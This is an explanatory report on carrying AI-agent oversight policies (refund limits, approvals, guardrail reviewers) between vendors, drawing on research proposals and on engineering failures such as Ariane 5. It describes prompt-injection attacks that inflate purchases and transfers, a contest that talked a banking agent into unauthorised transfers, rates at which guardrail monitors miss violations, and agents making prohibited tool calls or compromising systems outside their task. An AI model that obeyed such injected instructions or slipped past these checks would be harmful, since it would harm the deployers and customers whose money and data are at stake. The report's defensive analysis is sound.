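MAPL keeps track of earlier steps through attestations, signed records that a step has finished. For example, a policy can allow a data export only if there is an attestation that the data has been anonymised. A supervisor's approval could plausibly be recorded in the same way, although someone would have to build the step that requests it. Rajagopalan and Rao leave rate limits to "custom verifiers", pieces of code that an administrator adds. The retailer's limit of three refunds an hour would therefore be in code alongside the policy, and moving the policy to another system would mean porting that code too.

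The software has adapters for nine agent frameworks and protocols, each between 200 and 500 lines long, which suggests that connecting a new framework takes little work. In the researchers' own tests, it caught every violation in 174 cases and blocked nothing legitimate. The tests are less informative about everyday use, because a system can perfectly enforce a wrong policy. Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, so this is partly a vendor's proposal.

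Omega, a university project by Bodea, Misono and colleagues (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025), is designed to run agents on cloud computers without having to trust the cloud company. In its policy language, developers join conditions with "and", "or" and "not". A compiler translates these into Rego, and OPA evaluates the result outside the agent's own program.

Two of the conditions matter for oversight. `numCalls` counts how many times the agent has called a function, and `userAllows` asks the user for permission. Bodea and colleagues show how each would stop an attack. In one, a user asks for a guitar, and a hidden instruction says that guitars must be bought in pairs. The policy permits a purchase only while `numCalls` is at most one. In the other, a user asks to transfer 125 dollars, and a hidden instruction says to add 1,000. The policy requires `userAllows("transfer")`.

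Both examples depend on details outside the policy. The paper defines `numCalls` only as the number of calls to a function. If the count leaves out the call under review, "at most one" permits a second guitar. `userAllows` names the function but not the amount, so it helps only if the person can see that the transfer has grown to 1,125 dollars. In the retailer's case, the request might also go to the wrong person, because the policy calls for a supervisor but the user of a customer-service agent could be the customer who wants the refund.

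Omega's compiled Rego rules would run on the many other systems that can run OPA, but those systems would also have to count the calls and prompt the user. The language also helps with reuse, because an agent's provider can write a policy with blanks for details such as approved addresses, and each user can fill them in. Omega is still a research prototype, and Bodea and colleagues tested it without one of its planned layers of isolation.

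### Limits inside a credential

Limits can also go in a credential that the agent presents when it acts, rather than in a rules file that stays where it is installed. Uchibeke's proposed format, the Open Agent Passport, uses a signed "passport" that lists an agent's capabilities and limits. The paper's example passport allows an agent to fetch web pages, read files and charge payments of up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a day. Separate policy packs contain the rules that refer to these limits.

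Before each tool call, a hook in the agent client sends the request and the passport to a policy engine. The engine checks that the passport is active and lists the requested capability, that a policy pack exists for that capability, and that the agent's identity has been verified to the level the pack requires. It then compares the request with the limits. If any check fails, the engine denies the call. It signs a record of every decision.

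This helps an organisation that changes vendors. The retailer could give the new agent a passport with the old limits and keep the same refund pack. If the agent misbehaved, the retailer could have its passport suspended, and the engine would refuse all the agent's requests, whichever client sent them. The new client would still have to describe each refund with the amount, currency and reason code that the refund pack requires. If the new refund tool supplied no reason code, the engine would refuse all refunds, and the retailer would notice the problem quickly.

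The format covers only part of the retailer's policy. Passports can mark actions as needing approval, and the specification includes an "escalate" decision, but the reference software doesn't implement it. Deployments that need human approval currently handle it in their own applications. Version 1.0 also judges each call separately, so an agent could split one large payment into several small ones. The example passport has a daily cap, but policy rules can't refer to anything outside the current request, so it's unclear how the published procedure would add up the day's payments. A draft of version 1.1 includes running totals.

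Uchibeke's company, APort, tested the approach in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under the strictest one. Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as having no capabilities and a spending limit of zero, so an engine with that policy would also refuse honest transfers. The contest is good evidence that persuading the model does not change the engine's decision, but it provides no evidence that a policy can block bad transfers while allowing good ones.

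APort reports working hooks for five products, including Cursor, Claude Code and LangChain. The specification has an open licence and allows any organisation to issue passports. In the reference software, a single registry service issues them, so a retailer that relied on APort's registry would depend less on the agent vendor but would then depend on APort.

OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, lets a person give software access to an account without sharing a password. An OAuth token can show that an agent may use the payment service, but enforcing a limit of 500 dollars per refund normally requires a further check. The Open Agent Passport doesn't yet define how agents should pass authority to one another. Rajagopalan and Rao apply the MAPL rule to this case, so an agent that receives a task gets only the permissions that both it and the delegating agent hold.

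Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Uchibeke describes as covering industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. Competing drafts under the name AAuth also cover agent authorisation. A retailer that wanted to put its limits in credentials in 2026 would have had to choose a proposal without knowing which would last.

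### Descriptions of whole agents

*Agent Definition Language (ADL)* (Nederveld, 2026) proposes a single file that describes an agent, including its model, instructions, tools, permissions and the sensitivity of its data. The permissions cover network addresses, files, environment variables, commands and computing resources. In the example, an agent that processes invoices may read the invoice folder, write to a temporary folder and run two named programs, but it may not open a command shell or run for more than five minutes.

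Under ADL, anything the file doesn't permit is forbidden, and a specific denial overrides a general permission. ADL also has a good rule for products that can't apply part of the file, such as a restriction on network access. They must warn the user before running the agent, and should refuse to run it unless the user accepts the gap. Under Agent Plugins, by contrast, a client can ignore another client's safety hooks without any warning.

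Each tool in an ADL file can have a `requires_confirmation` setting, which is either true or false. A retailer with a single refund tool could not require confirmation only for refunds of 500 dollars or more. It could instead define two tools, one that accepts only smaller refunds and another for larger refunds that always needs confirmation. The permission fields also cannot express a rate limit, such as three refunds an hour.

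ADL also deliberately leaves out some of the oversight policy. Nederveld argues that escalation contacts and audit schedules change too often to belong in the agent's description, and that outsiders shouldn't see them. This is sensible for a file that an agent shows to other companies' systems, but a retailer that moved only its ADL file would transfer the requirement for confirmation without the names of the people who can give it.

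ADL is the work of one person, Nederveld, who submitted it as an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts are working documents that last for at most six months. Individuals can submit them, and a submission does not mean that the IETF supports the idea. This version of ADL expired on 19 September 2026, apparently without a successor. In June 2026, *Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)* (van Bussel, 2026) proposed another, competing vendor-neutral description of a whole agent, which covers its goal, instructions, tools and choice of models. That draft also has one author and expires on 27 December 2026.

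### Rules that websites publish

Websites, as well as deployers, can have rules for an agent. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that websites publish a file called `agent-permissions.json` to tell visiting agents what they may do. It is modeled on `robots.txt`, which websites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. Many sites now block all automated visitors because they can't tell helpful agents from harmful ones. Marro and colleagues hope that published rules will let sites admit the agents that comply.

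The file can contain precise rules about parts of a page. One example lets an agent click the "Post" button up to ten times an hour, and another requires human confirmation before the agent follows a link. The agent's browser software can check these rules before each click. The file can also contain guidelines in ordinary language, such as an instruction to add "_bot" to the username of any account the agent creates. The model receives these guidelines but may not follow them. The file can also direct agents to an interface designed for software, which is usually more reliable than clicking through pages.

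Marro and colleagues deliberately don't prescribe any enforcement. They argue that small websites couldn't afford it, and that methods for detecting and blocking agents will change faster than the rules. The history of `robots.txt` partly supports this choice. Major search engines have generally obeyed it because they benefit from good relations with websites, but companies that collect as much data as possible have often ignored it. A company that wants to keep its shopping agent from being blocked has a similar reason to comply.

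This kind of file is already independent of the agent's vendor, since the website writes it once for every visitor. But it can't replace the deployer's own policy. A site might permit an agent to buy things when the deployer does not, so a client should check both sets of rules and follow the stricter one. Marro and colleagues also point out that clients need to treat the file with suspicion, because a hostile site could hide a prompt injection in the guidelines. The researchers have released a Python library that applies the rules and a tool that generates the file.

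### How the proposals compare

The simplest proposals are small shared files, such as nlsmdn's lists of commands for four coding agents. These files can mark a command as "ask" but keep no history, which may be enough for one developer.

The larger formats could work together. A passport could hold the retailer's 500-dollar limit, a Rego rule could compare each refund with it, and an ACS manifest could make the client run that rule before every refund. The limit is easy to check because the refund amount appears in the tool call. Asking a supervisor is harder, because the product must find the right person, show them the relevant facts and record the answer. Most of the proposals leave this work to the client, and most also rely on the client or on extra code to count earlier actions. A retailer that adopted any of these formats would still need to rebuild part of its oversight for each new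 vendor.

The evidence of adoption in the table comes mostly from the proposers themselves.

| Format | Who writes the policy | Who enforces it | Can it express "ask a person"? | Does it remember earlier actions? | Who governs it | Evidence of adoption in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Control Specification | Deployer | Agent client, using the verdict from ACS | Yes, with "escalate" | No, the client supplies the history | Microsoft; a vendor project in public preview | Geordie imports and exports its formats; eleven partners endorse it |
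| MAPL | Organisation, its teams and the owners of tools | Checks built into each tool or service | Possibly, as a required attestation | Yes, through signed attestations | Two researchers, one at a security vendor | Its designers' adapters for nine frameworks and protocols |
| Omega | Agent's provider and user | Omega's own platform | Yes, but it asks the user | Yes, it counts calls | University researchers | Research prototype |
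| Open Agent Passport | Author of the policy pack; the passport sets the limits | Hook in the agent client | In the specification, but not in the reference software | Not in version 1.0 | APort; a vendor project with an open licence | APort reports five working integrations |
| ADL | Agent's provider | Product that runs the agent | Yes, for a whole tool | No | One person; an Internet-Draft that expired in September | None known |
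| `agent-permissions.json` | Website owner | Agent's browser software, voluntarily | Yes | Only to apply rate limits, which the agent's software must count | A group of academic and industry researchers | Reference library and file generator |
| nlsmdn's shared lists | One developer | Each coding agent | Yes, for listed commands | No | One person | The developer's own four agents |

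## Does a policy keep its meaning under another vendor's agent?

A retailer can copy its refund policy word for word into a new vendor's product and still get different decisions. The two products may count refunds differently, treat unlisted actions differently, or use different models to review text. Rules about a single, clearly described action usually keep their meaning, but spending limits and approval rules often don't. A rule that a model interprets can work much worse under a different model.

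### How a restriction gets lost

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, explain how a restriction can disappear even though every component does its job. A user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system gives the agent a credential to send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. The agent could now send any document to anyone, because no step checks that the document is the summary or that the recipient is Alice.

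This loss happens between the parts of a running system. A retailer that rewrites its policy for a new vendor takes the same risk, so Wei and Xiong's model of the problem is useful for both cases. They treat a policy *R* as a list of things the agent may do, plus restrictions on when and how it may do them. Let E(*R*) be the set of effects that *R* permits, where an effect is a consequence such as "400 dollars paid to this customer". A translation τ rewrites *R* for another system. Wei and Xiong assume that the list of permitted things arrives intact, because the receiving system refuses a policy if it has no name for one of them. A restriction that the receiving system can't express simply goes missing. The translated policy therefore permits everything the original did, and perhaps more:

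E(τ(*R*)) ⊇ E(*R*)

The composition theorem concerns an action that must pass two enforcement points, one applying policy *R*₁ and the other applying τ(*R*₂), a translation of policy *R*₂. Together they permit only effects in E(*R*₁) ∩ E(τ(*R*₂)), where E(*R*) is the set of effects that *R* permits. If the translation is "label-preserving", they permit only effects in E(*R*₁) ∩ E(*R*₂), so no restriction is lost. The same holds for any number of enforcement points in a chain.

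The theorem depends almost entirely on its definition of "label-preserving", which requires that labels on data, such as "confidential", arrive unchanged, and that E(τ(*R*)) = E(*R*) for every policy the message carries. The second requirement means that the translation must keep the policy's meaning, which is what a retailer would want to find out. The theorem shows that a series of translations preserves meaning if each one does. This helps an auditor find the step where a restriction was lost, but it gives no reason to expect that a real translation preserves meaning.

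Wei and Xiong say that current protocols don't meet the condition. Neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another, has fields for the labels or the restrictions. Wei and Xiong propose adding at least four fields: a label, a short fingerprint of the governing rules, a version number for the permission, and a sequence number. The fingerprint would reveal that a rule had gone missing, but not that the receiving product interprets the same rule differently.

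The theorem doesn't cover that second problem either, because in the model each restriction either has an exact equivalent in the new system or disappears. In practice, a restriction can also carry over with a different meaning.

### Moving the refund rule between two products

Suppose an old product and its replacement both accept the line "refund limit: 500". The old product applies the limit to each call, and the new one applies it to each day's total. Under the old product, the agent can pay ten refunds of 400 dollars in one day, or 4,000 dollars in total. Under the new one, it can pay only the first, because a second would bring the total to 800 dollars.

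The retailer would probably learn of this mistake within hours, from annoyed customers. The opposite move is more dangerous, because a retailer that had limited its refunds to 500 dollars a day would lose that limit. It might take longer to notice, since customers seldom complain about receiving a refund.

Even two products with daily limits can differ in what they count. Wei and Xiong prove that any number of agents can share a budget without exceeding it if a central ledger checks and sets aside each amount in a single step before the payment goes out. Each refund also needs an identifying key, so that a retry after a lost connection doesn't count as a second refund. But the proof covers only the budget for a single task. If the new product treats every customer conversation as a separate task with its own 500 dollars, it can pay out 5,000 dollars across ten conversations. To prevent this,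 the retailer needs one budget that covers all its tasks, and the new product has to support that.

A policy's effect also depends on how the product handles actions the policy doesn't mention. The new product comes with a tool for issuing store credit, which the old one didn't have. If the new product denies unlisted actions, as Cedar does, the agent can't use the tool, but if it allows them, the agent can issue store credit of any amount. The retailer could compare the two policy files line by line without noticing the problem, because the old engine denied unlisted actions by default and the file never stated that rule.

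A policy can state its own default. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026), each example policy includes a line stating that anything not explicitly permitted is prohibited. Whoever translates the policy can then see the default, though the new engine still has to enforce it.

Products also differ in how they settle conflicts between rules. Suppose one rule permits refunds below 500 dollars and another prohibits refunds to employees' own accounts. An engine that stops at the first matching rule would refund 300 dollars to an employee's own account if the permission came first, while an engine in which prohibitions always take precedence would refuse. Joshi and colleagues criticise existing engines for relying on rule order or priority numbers. In their own language, the policy's author states which of two rules takes priority.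 Their criticism isn't true of Cedar, where order makes no difference, but it's a fair warning about moving rules between engines that work differently.

Finally, suppose the new engine can answer only yes or no. The old policy sent refunds of 500 dollars or more to a supervisor, but now the retailer must set the agent to either allow or refuse them all. Allowing them removes the supervisor's check. Refusing them is safer, but staff then have to process every large refund outside the agent and may soon press for a higher limit.

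As a workaround, the retailer can write a rule that permits a large refund only if the request includes a valid record of a supervisor's approval, much like an attestation in MAPL. A yes-or-no engine can check for the record, though other software still has to obtain it. This makes the approval requirement portable, but not the process of asking for approval.

### What existing policy languages leave out

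Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists what a policy language for agents would need to express:

- rules about a whole chain of delegation, for example that every person and agent in the chain must hold a certain permission;
- the removal of a permission for the rest of a session, such as no external messages after the agent has read a finance document;
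- verdicts beyond allow and deny, including changing an action's details, postponing it and escalating it to a person;
- conditions that depend on what happened earlier in the session;
- separate instructions for the network, identity, device and data controls that carry out a decision.

Tallam says that Cedar and Rego each cover only part of this list, which somewhat understates what they can do. Rego can return a structured result as well as a yes or no, and Dogwood, released two months later, added conditions about earlier events to Cedar. But these features don't help much with portability, because a policy that uses them works only where the engine and the client both support them. Tallam suggests keeping an existing language for simple requests and handling the rest in a layer of software around it. If each vendor built its own layer, customers could move the simple rules but would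 have to rebuild the others.

Joshi and colleagues add to the list obligations, which are duties that follow from a permitted action. In their example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the chief information security officer. Cedar and Rego have no construct for obligations. An obligation is easy to lose when a policy moves between systems because it doesn't affect whether the action is permitted. Both systems would permit the installation, so a test that compared only their permissions would pass even if the duty to notify had been lost.

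Rules that refer to tools by name can also miss other tools that have the same effect. Tallam describes a policy that requires approval before an agent emails anyone outside the company. The agent invites an outsider to a meeting instead, and the calendar system sends that person the details without approval. Tallam proposes attaching the approval rule to the capability, "transmit information externally", whichever tool provides it. Wei and Xiong similarly want policies to refer to effects. A refund policy of this kind would cover "any payment or credit to a customer", so it would apply to the new product's store-credit tool from the first day. Someone would still have to record the effects of each vendor's tools. Wei and Xiong's guarantees depend on those records being accurate, and they acknowledge that nobody can prove this for a third party's closed service.

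A retailer could put whatever the new engine can't express into the agent's written instructions. This would preserve the wording, but the rule would then depend on the model's compliance. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measured compliance in test episodes designed to provoke violations. Claude Sonnet 5 made a prohibited tool call 98.5% of the time when it had not seen the policy, and 14.8% of the time when the policy was in its prompt. That is a large improvement, but it would not replace an engine that the retailer had relied on to stop every such call.

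### When a model does the reviewing

Guardrail models need separate treatment because their verdicts depend on their training as well as the written policy, and that training doesn't move with the policy.

A reviewer can enforce the same policy less accurately after its underlying model changes. In an example with invented numbers, an agent proposes 10,000 actions in a week, 50 of them harmful. The reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so it stops 45 harmful actions, misses 5, and flags about 100 harmless ones. After the vendor changes the model, the reviewer catches only 60% and wrongly flags 5%, so it stops 30 harmful actions, misses 20, and flags about 500 harmless ones.

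The reviewer misses four times as many harmful actions. The staff who check its alerts used to get about 145 a week, of which nearly a third were real. Now they get about 530, of which one in 18 is real. At two minutes per alert, checking them takes almost 18 hours a week, up from under five. Staff in that position may well start to approve things without reading them.

Measurements suggest that changes of this size can happen. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested a 106-line policy, written in ordinary language, for stopping employees from sending passwords, personal data or confidential material to a coding agent. Four models each used the same policy text to judge the same 927 prompts, 368 of which contained something the policy should stop.

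| Model | Caught | Missed, out of 368 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 13 | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 38 | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 132 | 14.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a catch rate of 86.4% to 96.5% across the four models, which leaves out the Llama result. That model is small and dates from 2024, so a vendor would be unlikely to choose it now. But even switching from the first model to Claude Haiku 4.5 would almost quadruple the misses. It would also reduce false alarms, so a retailer that looked only at staff complaints might think the guardrail had improved.

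Park and colleagues also rewrote the policy as JSON, a structured data format, and gave it to the best of the four models. That model then caught 92.7% and raised false alarms on 1.3%. A shared standard would probably use some structured format, so a policy's author could lose some protection just by converting the policy, even with the same vendor and model.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied rewording more systematically in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They gave models a written safety policy and records of what agents had done, and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe. Then they reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three human annotators confirmed, and asked again. They also ran the identical prompt several times to measure how much verdicts varied at random. Rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline. For three of the four main models,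 the most disruptive change was moving the exceptions from the middle of the rules to a section at the start, which a new vendor's template might require.

Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts concerned clear cases, where human labels were the same under a strict or lenient standard. The models did respond to real changes in the policy, since switching from a strict version to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the right direction. The four models were small, cheap ones like those companies use for routine screening. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes from rewording, so this problem may shrink as better models become cheap enough to review every action.

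Some guardrail models also rely on their training when they should follow the written policy. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking cases that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for applying policies, did so in only 36%. If a retailer dropped a rule, such a guardrail might go on enforcing it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) similarly found that image guardrails trained on a very strict or very lenient policy did badly when tested on other policies.

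Changing the model can also alter rules that nobody wrote down. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked four models to describe their safety policies in 45 categories of request. All four described the same type of rule, such as an absolute refusal or a conditional one, in only five categories. Two of the models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, are now old, and models often failed to follow the rules they described. Still, a retailer whose old agent refused certain requests without being told to shouldn't assume that a new one will.

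Newer models may differ less in how they apply a policy. When *AgentPolicyForge* used GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a third model as separate reviewers of proposed tool calls, between 10.5% and 16.6% of violations got through. That range is much narrower than the one Park and colleagues found, though the failure rate is still high for a safeguard. A written policy can therefore remain useful when moved between capable models, but its error rates have to be measured again each time.

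### Arden Syntax and the curly braces problem

Medical researchers have tried to share rules between computer systems for more than 35 years. *Issues and Structures for Sharing Medical Knowledge among Decision-Making Systems*, by Clayton, Pryor and colleagues, describes a June 1989 meeting at Columbia University's Arden Homestead conference centre, where researchers discussed how hospitals could exchange the medical expertise in their software. Several hospitals already had systems that warned doctors about problems such as abnormal test results, but each had written its own rules, and the researchers wanted to make them portable.

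The result was Arden Syntax, which became an official standard in 1992. *Evolution of the Arden Syntax* (Jenders, Adlassnig and colleagues, 2018) is a history of the language by people who helped develop it. Each rule, called a Medical Logic Module, contains enough knowledge to make one decision. It has separate slots for the event that triggers it, the data it needs, the logic, and the action to take, which is usually a message to a doctor. The language was meant to be simple enough for doctors to read and check.

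A module might warn a doctor when a patient's potassium level falls below a certain value. The comparison is the same in every hospital, but the instruction to fetch the latest potassium result depends on the hospital's database. No widely used standard for organising medical data existed at the time, so the designers let each hospital write that instruction in its own way, inside curly braces. A hospital that received the module could keep the logic but had to rewrite everything in the braces, which became known as the "curly braces problem".

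Arden Syntax succeeded in other ways. Several large vendors, including Siemens and McKesson, built it into their products, and many healthcare organisations used it. Its developers added loops, structured objects and fuzzy logic, often because programmers asked for them, and the language became harder for doctors to read. The curly braces problem remained, and Jenders and colleagues explain that a solution would have to deal with three differences between hospitals: how they organise data, how they query it, and which codes they use for the same test or illness.

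Later work addressed the problem by standardizing the data. HL7, the health-data standards body that took over Arden Syntax in 1998, developed the Virtual Medical Record, a common model of patient data for such rules. Evidence suggested it could represent most of the data that typical modules request. HL7 then produced a more general standard, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), which became more popular with medical software developers. Support for FHIR is the main change in Arden Syntax 3.0, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *HL7 Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems Edition 3.0* (2023). That version was released in December 2023 with trial status, 31 years after the first official version.

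Another approach is to define the data separately from the rules. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* tested the Guideline Definition Language, in which rules refer to shared definitions of clinical data instead of to any hospital's database. Hospitals can also keep the rules on a central service, which runs them on the patient data each hospital sends and returns a recommendation. Jenders and colleagues suggest that this removes the need for a common rule language, but the hospitals still have to send their data in a form the service accepts.

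Each retailer has to supply the local details that the refund policy refers to, which are the names of the tools, the field that contains the amount, the list of supervisors, and the meaning of "employee account". A standard such as the Agent Control Specification can fix the form of the policy and the points at which a client applies it, but not these details. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents that had an organisation's general rules but lacked the details about particular people and records that they needed to apply them. The agents broke the rules in 122 of 300 risky cases, compared with 286 when they had no rules. The rules helped, but a rule against sharing data with outsiders is of limited use to an agent that can't tell who is an outsider.

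Software can now do much of the work of rewriting agent policies, which it couldn't do for the medical rules of the 1990s. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which one model drafts Cedar rules from an agent's prompts, its tool descriptions and an organisation's written policies, and another criticises the drafts. On a medical benchmark, the resulting rules covered much more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. If such a system can fill in the local references for a new vendor in minutes, the curly braces problem becomes mainly one of checking the results. A formal proof can establish that the new rules never permit a refund of 500 or more, but not that the new tool counts in dollars.

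### Tests that travel with the policy

Supporters of portability can reply that a retailer needs only a set of conformance tests, not a proof that its policy will keep its meaning. The retailer can take the tests along with the policy and run them on the new product before any customer uses it. Each test describes a situation and the result the retailer expects. The tests below assume that the retailer's limit applies to each refund separately.

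| Test | Expected result | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Two refunds of 400 dollars on the same day | The agent pays both | The product treats the limit as a daily total |
| A call to a store-credit tool that the policy doesn't mention | No credit reaches the customer | The product allows unlisted actions |
| A refund of 300 dollars to an employee's own account | No money moves | The order of the rules decides conflicts |
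| A refund of 600 dollars | A supervisor receives the amount and the reason, and no money moves before the answer | The product can't ask, or asks the wrong person |
| The same refund while the approval system is down | No money moves | The product treats an error as permission |
| A refund of 400 dollars that the agent repeats after a lost connection | The customer receives 400 dollars once | The product doesn't recognise repeated requests |

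The expected results describe what happens to the money, because a correct verdict is no help if the client ignores it. Wei and Xiong recommend the same approach for a proposed benchmark, which would judge agents by their recorded effects and accept any safe way of completing a task. Such tests can use the same expected results for two products with different tools and policy languages, although someone has to connect the tests to each product. They also require a test environment with simulated payments, which the retailer would have to build or get from the new vendor.

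For exact rules like these, a single failure shows that something is wrong. But a guardrail model makes some errors under any vendor, so its tests need many examples and an agreed error rate. Companies could use Park and colleagues' 927 prompts for this. A company that ran them before switching from the first model to Llama 3.1 would have discovered the drop from 96.5% to 64.1%. Small test sets can miss such errors. On a set of 217 prompts, the same policy and model made no mistakes, but on the larger set they produced 13 misses and 17 false alarms. A guardrail has to catch about 300 harmful examples in a row before a company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar ones.

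Tests cover only the situations that someone thought of, and passing them doesn't show that the policy suits a deployment with different users and tools. A retailer should keep some of its tests private, because vendors can tune their products to pass published ones. It also has to rerun its tests whenever a vendor changes the model behind a guardrail, so it needs to know about those changes. Weng and colleagues propose a standard "Judge Card" that would help by reporting the exact version of a reviewing model, the date of the test, and how stable the model's verdicts are when the policy is reworded.

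## Is a configuration that is safe in one deployment safe in another?

A policy can keep its exact meaning after a move and still stop protecting people because its surroundings have changed. For example, one rule lets the retailer's agent refund less than 500 dollars without asking. In the old deployment, refunds went only to the card that had paid for the order, so a thief who broke into a customer's account gained nothing by requesting one. In the new deployment, customers can choose where the money goes, so the thief can collect up to 499 dollars at a time. The policy engine still returns the same verdicts, and the retailer's conformance tests all pass.

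This isn't translation loss, since every restriction arrived intact. The policy relied on a condition outside itself that nobody had written down.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents involving software, has argued for decades that safety is a property of whole systems, not of their parts. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) uses a gun to explain the difference between safety and reliability. Firing a gun in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, endangers nobody. Firing the same gun in a crowded mall is dangerous, although the gun is just as reliable there.

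Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, examined five accidents from the 1990s and found that in most cases the components did what their specifications required, but the way they worked together caused the trouble. Leveson concludes that safe use of software in another environment "provides no information about its safety in the current one". She thinks reused software is probably less safe than new software because its designers made their decisions for a different system.

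Whether a permission policy is safe depends on the system it is part of. For example, we can't tell whether a refund limit of 500 dollars is safe without knowing what the customers buy, who can request a refund and what the payment service checks.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies Leveson's method of hazard analysis to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts, with tools to list events, change events and send email. In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, accidentally revealing the reason. Each tool call is part of the agent's normal job, so a policy that judged the calls one at a time would allow them all. The same policy might be adequate for a calendar that held only meeting-room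 bookings.

In this method, the analyst identifies the people a system affects and what each of them could lose, then works out which behaviour could cause those losses and writes rules against it. For the calendar agent, one rule bars emails from including anything private to someone other than the recipient. Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of the agent and found that the rules prevented the leaks that occurred without them, at least for sequences of limited length. A new deployment has different people and different possible losses, so somebody has to redo the analysis, though much of the old one may still apply.

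Experiments also suggest that an agent's safety depends on more than its model. A harness is the software around a model, roughly the agent client with its prompts and tools. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on 128 workflows and found that the safety ranking of the models could change substantially with the harness. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), which covered the clients Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, found more violations when several agents worked on a task together.

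OpenAI has reported a much larger effect, described in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). In preliminary tests, the measured tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with a research setup. The figure applies only to one evaluation, but a deployer who relied on such a result and then changed the harness would have to measure again. It's also hard to separate the effect of a harness from that of its prompts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested six models directly and through three harnesses, notes that each harness has its own prompts, so any effect can only be attributed to the two together.

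These experiments vary the harness but not the customers or the payment system, so they are better evidence that a model's safety record doesn't transfer than that a policy's record doesn't.

Leveson's "no information" is too strong if taken literally. A retailer that changes vendor but keeps its customers, payment service and supervisors has learned something from two years without a large fraud. But it can't tell which lessons still apply until it compares the old surroundings with the new ones, and that comparison is most of what Leveson asks for. She accepts that people will reuse software, provided they first analyse its safety in the new system, because testing alone is not enough.

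### Ariane 5

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One of its functions aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its final seconds, the launch team could restart it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it for "commonality" with Ariane 4.

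During flight, the function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. The value stayed within that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit about 37 seconds after main engine ignition. The conversion failed, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit had identical software and shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later.

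The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. *Put it in the contract*, an article on the accident, defends such choices on the grounds that if you have proved a condition impossible, "you are entitled not to check for it". It calls the loss a reuse error, not a testing error. That is a little generous to the original engineers, since the Inquiry Board found that nobody had fully analysed what values the variable that overflowed could take after lift-off. But the missing check did no harm on any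 Ariane 4 flight.

When the software moved to Ariane 5, the reason for leaving out the check was hard to find in the documentation. The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the software's specification. Nobody tested the units with that trajectory, and the full-system simulations used software stand-ins for them. According to the Board, either a ground test with simulated flight signals or a declaration of the software's limits would have exposed the problem. The Board thought such a declaration should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. The accident is a warning about careless reuse, but also evidence that writing down assumptions can make reuse safer.

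The error handling also suited a different situation. The specification required a unit to shut down after any software exception. That makes sense if a random hardware fault affects one unit and a healthy backup can take over, but here both units had the same design error. The Agent Control Specification has a similar default of denying an action after any error. This is usually safe for refunds. But if a bank used the same default for an agent that blocks stolen cards, a stolen card would keep working whenever the policy engine failed.

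### The Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses that killed or seriously injured patients. Ariane 5 exposed reused software to conditions outside its range, whereas the Therac-25 reused software without a safeguard that had previously backed it up.

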